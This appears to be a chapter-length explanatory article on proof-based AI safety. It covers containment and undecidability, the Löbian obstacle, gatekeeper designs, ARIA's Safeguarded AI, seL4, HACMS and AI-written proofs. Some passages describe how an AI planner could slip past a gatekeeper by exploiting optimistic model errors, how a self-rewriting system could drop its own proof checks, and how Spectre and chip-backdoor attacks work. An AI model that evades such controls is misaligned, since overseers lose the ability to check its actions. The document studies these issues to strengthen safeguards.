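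"Useful" here means useful according to the utility function, so if the function omits something people care about, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. The axioms about the environment must also be correct, as must a shield's plant model. Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, that a rewrite may even remove the proof searcher, so a Gödel machine may eventually stop requiring proofs. Requiring proof that each change is beneficial also excludes most of what developers do now, since they usually try a change and measure the result.

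### What undecidability rules out

Some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Suppose a program, Halt, always decided this correctly. Someone could then write a second program that takes a program's text, uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so Halt cannot exist.

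Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem concerns behaviour, so it doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to AI far more intelligent than people. They suppose that a function called Harm can decide whether any program will harm humans. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one can build a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ stops on $I$. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist.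 Since a superintelligent machine could run any program, they conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on what "contain" means. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it act when it would not, so leaving the machine switched off does not count as containment. In verification terms, they have shown that no checker can be both sound (blocking every harmful program) and complete (allowing every harmless one). A checker can still be sound if it sometimes blocks harmless programs.

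The usual reply is that undecidability is about arbitrary programs, and engineers can choose to build only programs they know how to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

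The point about the language is weak. The seL4 kernel is written in C, which can express any program in the relevant sense, and it still has a proof. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from settling particular hard cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, and note that about 40 cases were still open for programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a machine-checked proof, although no algorithm can do so for every size.

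Proof-carrying code avoids having to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Its checker only tests whether the attached proof is valid, which takes a limited number of steps. But it rejects safe programs whose suppliers could not find a proof. With a shield, the learner can be any program, even one that might run forever, as long as the shield uses the backup action when no proposal arrives in time.

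The reply meets the objection from Rice's theorem, and it meets the containment argument as a claim that safety is impossible in principle. It doesn't show that any program engineers know how to verify could do everything people want from advanced AI. Alfonseca and colleagues may turn out to be right that a program that capable can't be verified, but that would be for practical reasons, not because of their theorem.

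### Trusting a successor

A different problem arises when an AI has to approve its own replacement. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in some logical system $T$, that the action is safe. A wants to build a faster successor, B, that follows the same rule with the same system $T$. To approve this, A might reason as follows:

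1. B acts only if $T$ proves that the action is safe. (A can check this by reading B's code.)
2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever B does will be safe.

Step 2 looks harmless, but A cannot prove it. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

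$T$ can prove "if I can prove $P$, then $P$ is true" only for statements $P$ that it can prove anyway. If $P$ is "0 = 1", the quoted sentence means that $T$ does not contradict itself, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. A would therefore have to prove separately that each of B's future actions is safe, but A builds B because it cannot work out all those actions in advance.

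A could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, which $T$ can prove to be reliable. But that successor could only approve one with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

Building only verifiable programs does not remove this obstacle, because it comes from A's logic rather than from any complexity in B. It remains even if B is short, clear and exactly like A. It helps to require A to prove only step 1, that B takes only actions that $T$ proves safe. The people who chose $T$ can then be the ones who judge it reliable, as with every other mathematical proof. In practice, engineers could keep one fixed checker outside both agents and require B to submit its proofs to it, just as A did.

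This works until someone wants to replace the checker. If the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would have accepted, $T$ can often prove this, and the replacement is no problem. But if the new checker uses stronger axioms, $T$ cannot prove that they are reliable. Having a checker verify itself doesn't help either, because the error that makes it faulty could also make it approve itself, as *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) points out. People would have to decide whether to trust the new axioms without a proof in $T$.

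## Can proof cover a general-purpose AI acting in the world?

A gatekeeper for an AI that can write software, advise doctors and send orders to a laboratory needs a far broader model than a shield for a train does. Advocates of proof accept this but think the attempt is still worth making, mainly because they expect other methods to fail against an opponent cleverer than the people who designed the safeguards.

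### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA, spread it with drones and publicise the attack through automated accounts. In their scheme, proofs would block the attack at every stage. Data centres would run only certified programs, DNA synthesis machines would not start without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one. Secure hardware would check each action against a formal rule before allowing it, an arrangement they call a provable contract. The device would be unable to break the rule, so the contract would not rely on the threat of punishment as an ordinary one does. They compare the policy to drug approval, where a company must show that a product is safe before selling it, except that machines would do the checking.

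Advocates of proof prefer it to testing because an adversary will look for the situations that testers missed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Human judgement is no better protection, because a clever enough adversary can manipulate people's beliefs or fake the evidence for them. A valid proof stays valid regardless of who wrote it or why.

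Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a safety property can be violated if it has no proof. Their argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees only that some situation consistent with the axioms violates the property. This is convincing for a computer program, because a full description of the machine and its inputs leaves nothing else to vary. It is less convincing for a machine acting in the world. Suppose the only axiom about a railway's slope is that it runs downhill by at most 5%, and a train can stop in time on slopes of up to 3%. There is no proof that the train is safe, but if the real track is level, no adversary can exploit the lack of one. A missing proof can therefore mean that the system has a flaw, or just that the engineers know too little about its surroundings. Either way they have no guarantee, which is enough for the practical argument.

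### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro would like to replace neural networks with verified code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which they wrote with 15 other researchers, also allows the AI to remain a network that nobody understands, provided that its outputs have to pass a check. The proposal adds three parts to the AI:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
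- The safety specification says which effects are acceptable, ideally with risk limits that come from public deliberation.
- The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

The most demanding condition is that the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The specification must also be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system gains nothing by pushing further, as it would with a goal that it pursues as far as it can.

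With a gatekeeper, the three parts work together roughly as follows:

1. People agree on the specification, and experts write or audit the world model.
2. The AI proposes an output, such as a plan, a design or a program.
3. The gatekeeper tries to establish that the output meets the specification in the world model, using any proof that the AI has supplied.
4. If the check succeeds, the output takes effect, perhaps for a limited time. If it fails, nothing happens.
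5. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows, and a simpler backup system takes over if they disagree.

This approach appeals partly because a world model may be simpler than the AI. The rules of chess fit on a page and are all that is needed to check that a program's moves are legal, but nobody could write down everything a strong chess program has learned. Proponents hope the rules of medicine or a power grid are also simpler than the skill of acting well within them, though *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats this as an open question whose answer may differ by field.

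The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
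| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 8: a search that can state how much it has left uncovered | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 gives a sound bound, but its proof may be too long for people to read. That is acceptable if they can trust a small program to check it. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors precisely and its users loosely.

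The scales measure how valuable success would be, not how likely it is. Writing a level 7 specification would also solve most of moral philosophy. A level 4 world model would be a verified simplification of the laws of physics and, by the proposal's own account, would take an immense amount of computation to produce. The more practical examples combine a strong verifier with a narrow specification.

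### A DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens

One of these examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical unit, labelled A, C, G and T, and the machine builds chains to order. To prove this, engineers would have to list the pathogens and describe the chemistry, how the machine works, and what customers can do with several orders.

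Biologists have to supply the list, because only experiments and medical records can show which sequences make people ill. Comparing an order with the list is mathematics, but the same protein can be written in many ways. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and each group stands for one of 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) or for "stop". There are 64 groups, so most amino acids have several spellings. If 20 amino acids in a row have three spellings each, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, ways to write the same piece of protein. The checker can avoid listing them by translating each order into protein first, and programmers can prove that this catches every spelling. But a protein with a few different amino acids might be just as dangerous or completely harmless, so biologists also have to decide how much variation the checker should catch.

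The model of the chemistry might have each cycle add exactly one letter, the one the program specified, but real chemistry is less exact. If each step works on 99.5% of the chains, only about 37% of 200-letter chains come out as ordered, and the rest are sequences that nobody requested or checked. The specification therefore has to limit the probability of making a listed sequence instead of forbidding it. That probability can be calculated mathematically from the error rate, but the error rate comes from measurements, which apply only to conditions like those in which they were taken.

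The machine's software must send the valves only orders that the checker has approved, without altering them. Programmers can prove that it does this, using methods like those used for the seL4 kernel. But no proof can establish that the valves work, that the bottles contain what their labels say, or that nobody has rewired the machine since it left the factory. Checking these things requires inspection or sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that erase a device's cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, so that nobody can take over the hardware.

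The hardest part to specify is what customers do with the chains they order. Laboratories can join short chains into long ones, so a customer could assemble a listed sequence from orders that each look harmless. The checker therefore has to look for fragments of listed sequences, and someone has to decide how long a fragment must be to count. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible fragments of ten letters, and a pathogen with 10,000 letters contains up to 1% of them. If the letters were random, a harmless order of 1,000 letters would match about nine by chance, so the machine would reject almost every order. With 30 letters there are about $10^{18}$ possible fragments, so chance matches would be very rare, but the checker would miss shorter pieces of a pathogen. Mathematics can describe this trade-off, but how short a piece must be to be useless depends on laboratory technique,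 which keeps improving.

Customers could also divide their orders among several machines. The property then concerns the combined history of all the machines, so a proof about one machine cannot establish it. The machines would need a shared, secure record of orders, and the guarantee would not cover any machine outside the system.

Even so, a synthesiser that provably rejects everything on a list is much safer than one that makes anything requested. The uncertain steps are also explicit, so specialists can work on each one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* counts this version among the easier tasks. It also describes a much more ambitious version, in which an AI would verify for any given sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. The world model would then have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease, including diseases nobody has seen. Much of the dispute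 about guaranteed safe AI arises because critics attack the ambitious version while advocates defend the modest one.

### Does a proof about a model protect anyone in the world?

Critics object that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Aircraft carry verified software, for example, but no manufacturer offers a proof that its aircraft will not crash. The critics think anyone seeking a guarantee will get, at most, one that covers a rough approximation of the world for a short time.

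Advocates reply that engineers already rely on approximations to keep people safe. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. If engineers wrote their design rules in a formal language, an AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows every rule.

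This would be useful, but bridge rules assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and exploit something the rules leave out. Proof of compliance therefore gives the least assurance against a clever adversary, which is the threat that led people to demand proofs.

The proposal's main answer is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose that a plan is proved safe for $n$ steps, and that the world model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

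$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, this gives 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. The calculation is sound, but $\varepsilon$ has to come from data or expert judgement rather than from a proof, and it has to remain valid for the actions the AI chooses.

That last condition is difficult to meet. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that AI systems learn from data, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still lead to unsafe choices. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 plans, each with a true 5% risk of causing harm, and the world model estimates each risk with a random error of typically one percentage point. On average, the plan that looks safest will have an estimated risk of about 1.8%. A gatekeeper with a limit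 of 2% would approve it in about three cases out of four. This can happen without any bad intentions on the AI's part, because it only has to choose the plan with the lowest estimated risk.

Cautious upper limits on each plan's risk help if they hold for every plan at once. If the gatekeeper's limits are certain to be correct, searching through more plans cannot defeat them. But if each limit is correct with 99.9% confidence, about one in 1,000 plans will have a limit that is too low, and a capable planner may find that plan. Both sides accept that a guarantee is only relative to a model, but they disagree about whether anyone can put a trustworthy limit on the model's errors while a powerful AI searches for plans.

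### Are there good enough models of biology and society?

No adequate model exists for many of the dangers that people worry about most. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois published a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest living cells, a bacterium with a stripped-down genome. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need accurate data about the particular body it was simulating, and nobody knows how to collect most of that data. Predicting how a false rumour will affect an election seems even harder.

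Some advocates answer that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. This may well be true, but knowing those laws isn't enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself notes that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

A proof does not always need a simulation. A Lyapunov function shows where a system will end up without anyone calculating its path. Similarly, a world model can allow for every possible behaviour of something unpredictable. For example, a proof that a car will not hit pedestrians might assume only that they move at no more than 3 metres per second, without modelling why they cross streets. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop, and a pedestrian can move at most 6 metres in that time. Ignoring reaction time,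 the car cannot hit anyone while it is moving if nobody is within 6 metres of those 10 metres of road when it starts braking.

The method forces a system to act cautiously. If people may stand a metre from its path, the car has to slow down to about 6 kilometres per hour, a brisk walking pace. For an AI that gives advice, the method can fail completely. If readers might react to a message in any way at all, any message might lead to harm, and the only provably safe output is silence. To approve anything useful, the gatekeeper needs a model that rules out some reactions, and that model has to come from psychology or sociology.

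Engineers can also replace the hard question of whether a DNA sequence is dangerous with the easier one of whether a biosafety committee has approved it. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts can check cryptographic signatures, so a synthesiser could refuse every sequence the committee has not signed, without needing a model of disease. The committee would still assess the biology by its usual methods and could still make mistakes. The proof would show only that nobody can bypass the committee. Researchers would have to wait for approval of new sequences, a delay that may be acceptable for DNA but not for every sentence a chatbot writes.

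*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues more generally that good enough world models must be possible if AI can be dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate picture of the world. But that picture may be encoded in the AI's weights in a form nobody can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a gatekeeper has to judge every plan correctly, so a world model good enough for an attack may not be good enough for the gatekeeper.

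The critics have the stronger argument when the specification covers harm in general, and the advocates do when someone can find a narrow rule that doesn't depend on scientific knowledge we don't yet have. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme published in May 2026, Nora Ammann concedes that for models of epidemics, the climate and economies, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model does not contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about the climate.

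### What happens when the world changes?

A world model can also go out of date. New viruses appear, companies replace their software, and drivers who get used to self-driving cars may start to behave differently around them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that designers should assume such changes will happen, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

This is the reason for the monitor, the time limits and the backup system. A gatekeeper could approve a plan for one day and require a new proof the next morning. Shorter plans are also easier to verify.

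This approach works best when errors show up quickly and the damage is reversible. If a power grid's frequency drifts from the prediction, a monitor can react before a blackout. But if a gatekeeper wrongly approves a new organism, the first observation that contradicts the model may be an outbreak. The proof for the approved plan would still be valid and the monitor would still be working properly, but the warning would come too late to prevent the harm.

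The proposal also suggests that guarantees could take little work over time, because developers could reuse the same specifications and methods for each new AI. This is plausible for the mathematics, which does not go out of date, but experts would have to keep auditing the world models as the world changes. How much work this would take is unclear, because nobody has maintained a broad enough world model.

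### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

A laboratory that receives a synthesiser with a valid proof can check the proof in minutes, but it also has to know that the machine matches the description, with no hidden circuit or faulty part. A chatbot's users have even less evidence, because they might receive a proof about a model and have no way to tell whether that model is writing the answers. Critics conclude that proofs would need continuous, intrusive inspections, which companies may refuse and which could create security risks.

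Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware to supply the missing evidence through tamper sensors, signed records of where each part came from, and designs that are easy to inspect. But they present these as research problems, not finished technology. In one attack they describe, someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip, and repeatedly running a rare instruction charges it until it opens a way in. They suggest protecting the factory and supply chain, and designing chips so that sensors are sure to detect such changes.

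Ammann also lists the problem as unsolved. She writes that people who did not produce a proof need a good reason to believe that it is about the system in question and not another. She expects work on secure hardware and supply chains to help, along with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The two sides largely agree that the problem is difficult but disagree about whether engineers can solve it before they need to.

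### A British attempt to build a gatekeeper

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, was to be the largest test of these ideas. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead writers of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it. The original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists a budget of £59 million.

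One strand of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme would have funded specialised AI systems to use the programme's modelling and proof tools. ARIA cancelled that strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview about the decision, Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for the strand went to the tools instead, including languages for describing systems, databases for proofs, and ways for people to audit what AI systems write.

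In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical processes. It said the plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had ruled this out. A gatekeeper protects people only from an AI that has to go through it, so even a perfect one leaves much of the danger in place if anyone can download a comparable model and run it without a gatekeeper.

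In the plan of May 2026, Ammann, who had taken over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

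ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand because AI was improving faster than planned, not because it had built a gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI and found that it failed. The cancellation is not an admission that guaranteed safe AI does not work. The faster progress is mildly encouraging for the verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro had worried that an AI able to turn its own knowledge into verified code might have to be as capable as a person, and so might arrive too late to help with safety. Dalrymple's account suggests that useful help with proofs may come earlier. The judgement about international agreement concerns politics and would apply even if the technology were ready.

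ARIA's choice of cybersecurity is consistent with the critics' view that world models are the main obstacle, but it is not strong evidence for that view. A program's text is already exact, so a formal model can match it far more closely than any model can match a patient or an economy. If the critics are right, we would expect proof to succeed first in software. But ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because AI-assisted attacks are an urgent problem and software projects show results quickly.

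One surviving project gives some idea of how much work a world model requires. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry before building mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. That is manageable for one industry, and the result could be valuable. But a general-purpose AI might need models of thousands of such fields and of how they affect one another.

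ARIA accepted applications for cybersecurity projects until 1 July 2026. It wanted some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. The attackers matter because they can look for faults in the assumptions as well as in the code. Success would be good evidence that AI can help people produce verified software that withstands real attacks, but it would not test the broader world model. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has not yet decided whether to fund another round of applications that year.

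## What can be proved about the software and hardware an AI runs on?

An AI model runs on processors, under an operating system, alongside programs that pass it data and carry out its requests. This hardware and software is much easier to verify than the model. People designed it, usually with some description of what each part should do, and can redesign any part that is too hard to prove correct. By contrast, nobody wrote down what a trained network's weights should compute, and training the network to make proofs easier usually lowers its accuracy.

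### A kernel with a proof

One mistake in an operating-system kernel can undermine every program that runs on it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the original proof of the seL4 kernel, which they believed was the first for a complete general-purpose kernel. At the time, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines the effect of every request a program can make, without explaining how the kernel carries it out. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them. Let $s$ be a state of the C code and $\sigma$ a state of the abstract specification, and write $R(\sigma, s)$ for "$\sigma$ correctly describes $s$". The researchers proved that

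$$\text{if } R(\sigma, s) \text{ and } s \to s', \text{ then some } \sigma' \text{ has } \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma', s').$$

Whenever the C code takes a step, the specification allows a matching one. Applying this to each step in turn covers runs of any length, just as a one-step check with a Lyapunov function does for a controller.

In the model, programs running on the kernel can do anything to the memory they can access, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and an attacker cannot take it over by sending a badly formed request.

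Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and methods, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need only six person-years of proof. The proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had exposed 16. The researchers also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. For example, it ran on one processor with interrupts mostly switched off, which greatly reduced the number of possible orders of events.

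The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (the program that turns C into processor instructions), the assembly code, the start-up code, the cache handling and the hardware were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the kernel's compiled code does what the C code does, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, and a proof that the kernel enforces its access rules.

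### Red teams against verified vehicles

The best-known test of such software against real attackers was the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes it from its managers' point of view. Professional attackers, called a red team, had full access to the source code and design documents but could attack only remotely. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

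The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. It could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. Engineers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They proved that the new code never reads or writes outside its own memory, and that the quadcopter ignores any message without valid credentials. After another six weeks, the red team had not found a way in.

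The next test is more relevant to AI. The engineers added a second computer to the quadcopter and used seL4 to divide it into two partitions. One held the critical code, and the other held Linux and a camera program, neither of which had been verified. They gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux partition, so the attack began inside the machine. Boeing did much the same with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two people. The red team could not get out of its partition or disrupt either aircraft. During one quadcopter flight, the team destroyed the camera program, but everything needed to fly kept working.

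This was a strong result, because the attackers could run any program they liked and the engineers had verified only part of the software. But the red team's failure is a test result rather than a proof, and six weeks of work by one team is limited evidence of what an attacker with far more time or skill could do. The verified software also had flaws at first. According to DARPA (2025), the red-team exercises identified weaknesses and vulnerabilities for the engineers to address.

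### Proving a circuit correct

Chip designers describe a circuit in a language similar to a programming language, stating what each register (a small store for a few bits) will hold after each tick of the clock. Software turns this description into logic gates and then into a physical layout. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulation is still the main way to look for mistakes, but that engineers also use two kinds of proof.

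Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a circuit give the same output for every input. Suppose an engineer writes "a and (b or c)", and the design software builds "(a and b) or (a and c)". A solver searches for values of a, b and c that make the outputs differ. None of the eight combinations does, so the circuits are equivalent. For larger circuits, the solver rules out many combinations at once.

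Model checking proves a property of a circuit's behaviour over time. For example, it can prove that two parts of a chip that share a connection to memory never both have permission to use it at the same time. A model checker starts from the circuit's initial state, follows every possible input, and looks for a reachable state in which both have permission. But a circuit with 100 one-bit registers has $2^{100}$ possible states, or about $10^{30}$, and modern chips have tens of billions of transistors or more. Engineers therefore prove selected properties of selected blocks and simulate the rest.

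An expensive mistake in 1994 persuaded the chip industry to take proof more seriously. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. The division circuit used a table of 1,066 values, and five of them were missing. Intel estimated that only one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, which is why ordinary testing had missed the problem. Intel could not correct the circuit with a software update, so it offered replacements and set aside $475 million. Trying to prove the circuit correct would have exposed the five gaps, because a proof would have had to show that every value in the table met a simple condition.

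AMD, Intel's main competitor, soon had a machine-checked proof of the division method in its own K5 processor. By 2009 Intel's engineers reported that proof had replaced much of the simulation for the part of the Core i7 processor that does arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that verification still accounts for 60–70% of the cost and time of developing a chip.

These proofs are about the design. They do not show that the factory built the chip correctly, that it will keep working as it ages, or that nobody will attack it physically. They also cover only the properties that engineers thought to state.

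### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a class of attacks called Spectre, which affected most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts doing it. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. An attack can work as follows:

1. A program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading the list. The attacker requests a position outside it, where a secret byte is stored.
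2. The processor guesses that the check will pass and reads the secret byte early. It then uses the byte to choose which of 256 memory locations to load.
3. The check fails and the processor discards the results. But the location it loaded stays in the cache, a small and fast store of recently used data.
4. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations. The fastest one reveals the secret byte.

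The processor had met its specification, which defined what registers and memory should contain after each instruction but not how long each instruction should take. A proof that the processor met this specification would therefore have been correct but would not have prevented the attack.

Proofs about software had the same gap. The seL4 proof about information flow covers data that passes through the memory and registers in its model. seL4's developers had said before Spectre that the proof did not cover timing. On an affected processor, the theorem is still true, but one program may be able to read another's secrets. Kernel developers can reduce the danger by clearing caches and other shared stores when they switch between programs, but this works only if the processor lets them clear every store that matters.

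The CompCert compiler is a more encouraging example of errors outside a proof. Its developer, Xavier Leroy, proved that the compiled program behaves as the original C program does. Fisher and colleagues report that John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, Regehr's tests found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle section that they had found in every other compiler. Because the proof removed the errors it covered, engineers could concentrate on its assumptions.

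### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few organisations could afford such proofs. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. AI systems can now do much of this work. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust who or what wrote a proof if a sound checker accepts it.

A short program shows why this division of labour suits language models. It adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. The variables $i$ and $s$ start at 0, and while $i < n$, the program adds 1 to $i$ and then adds $i$ to $s$. To prove that it ends with $s = n(n+1)/2$, we need a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Here it is

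$$s = \frac{i(i+1)}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad i \le n.$$

The invariant $s = i(i+1)/2$ is true at the start, when $i$ and $s$ are both 0. If it is true before a pass, the pass adds $i + 1$ to $s$, which gives $(i+1)(i+2)/2$, so it is still true afterwards. When the loop ends, $i = n$, so $s = n(n+1)/2$, which is the required answer.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, but a verifier can often check a proposed one quickly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) had language models propose invariants for C programs and used a conventional verifier to check them. With the best model, their tool solved 431 of 499 problems on a single local machine. A simple search with no language model was enough for 75 of the 499.

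Writing both the program and the proof is harder. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues including Tegmark, calls this "vericoding" and provides 12,504 formal specifications to test it. Unmodified language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps.

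Most of those tasks required a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 projects, each with several interdependent parts. The projects had 2,705 specifications in total, and a project counted as solved only if an agent proved all of its specifications. The best agent solved 27 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent. The agents often tried to prove each specification separately, although the harder projects needed a shared library of intermediate results.

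The largest AI-assisted proofs are much bigger than these tests. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software, including encryption and the protocols that protect internet connections. The verifier proved 49,280 statements about the software. These proofs show that selected parts compute the right result and that the rest has no run-time errors. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand.

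In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching. The two projects proved different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison of the effort involved.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
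| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort on the proof | About 20 person-years, including tools | 102 days, including tools |
| Level of the proof | C code on one processor | Compiled code on eight processor cores |
| Main gaps | Compiler, assembly and start-up code, caches, hardware | Leaks between programs, guarantee of progress, accuracy of the hardware model |

Fisher and colleagues had advised engineers not to verify existing code, because writing the code and its proof together is easier. But xv6 already existed, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in it apart from fixing the 11 bugs they found. With AI help, engineers may therefore be able to verify some systems that weren't designed to be verified. The work was still far from automatic. The researchers planned the proof, were closely involved in designing its specifications, and gave the agents instructions about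 three times as long as their paper.

A program called Rocq checks the 1.6 million lines, so nobody needs to read them, but people still have to read the theorem. One part of it states that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can reply only with "hello world" or one of several listed errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to run xv6 to confirm that it replies.

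### Proving the wrong thing

A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people wanted. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) points out that the user might want to keep one 2, leaving 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove both, leaving 1, 3, 4. An AI could write a program for either and prove that it meets the specification. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say which specification is right.

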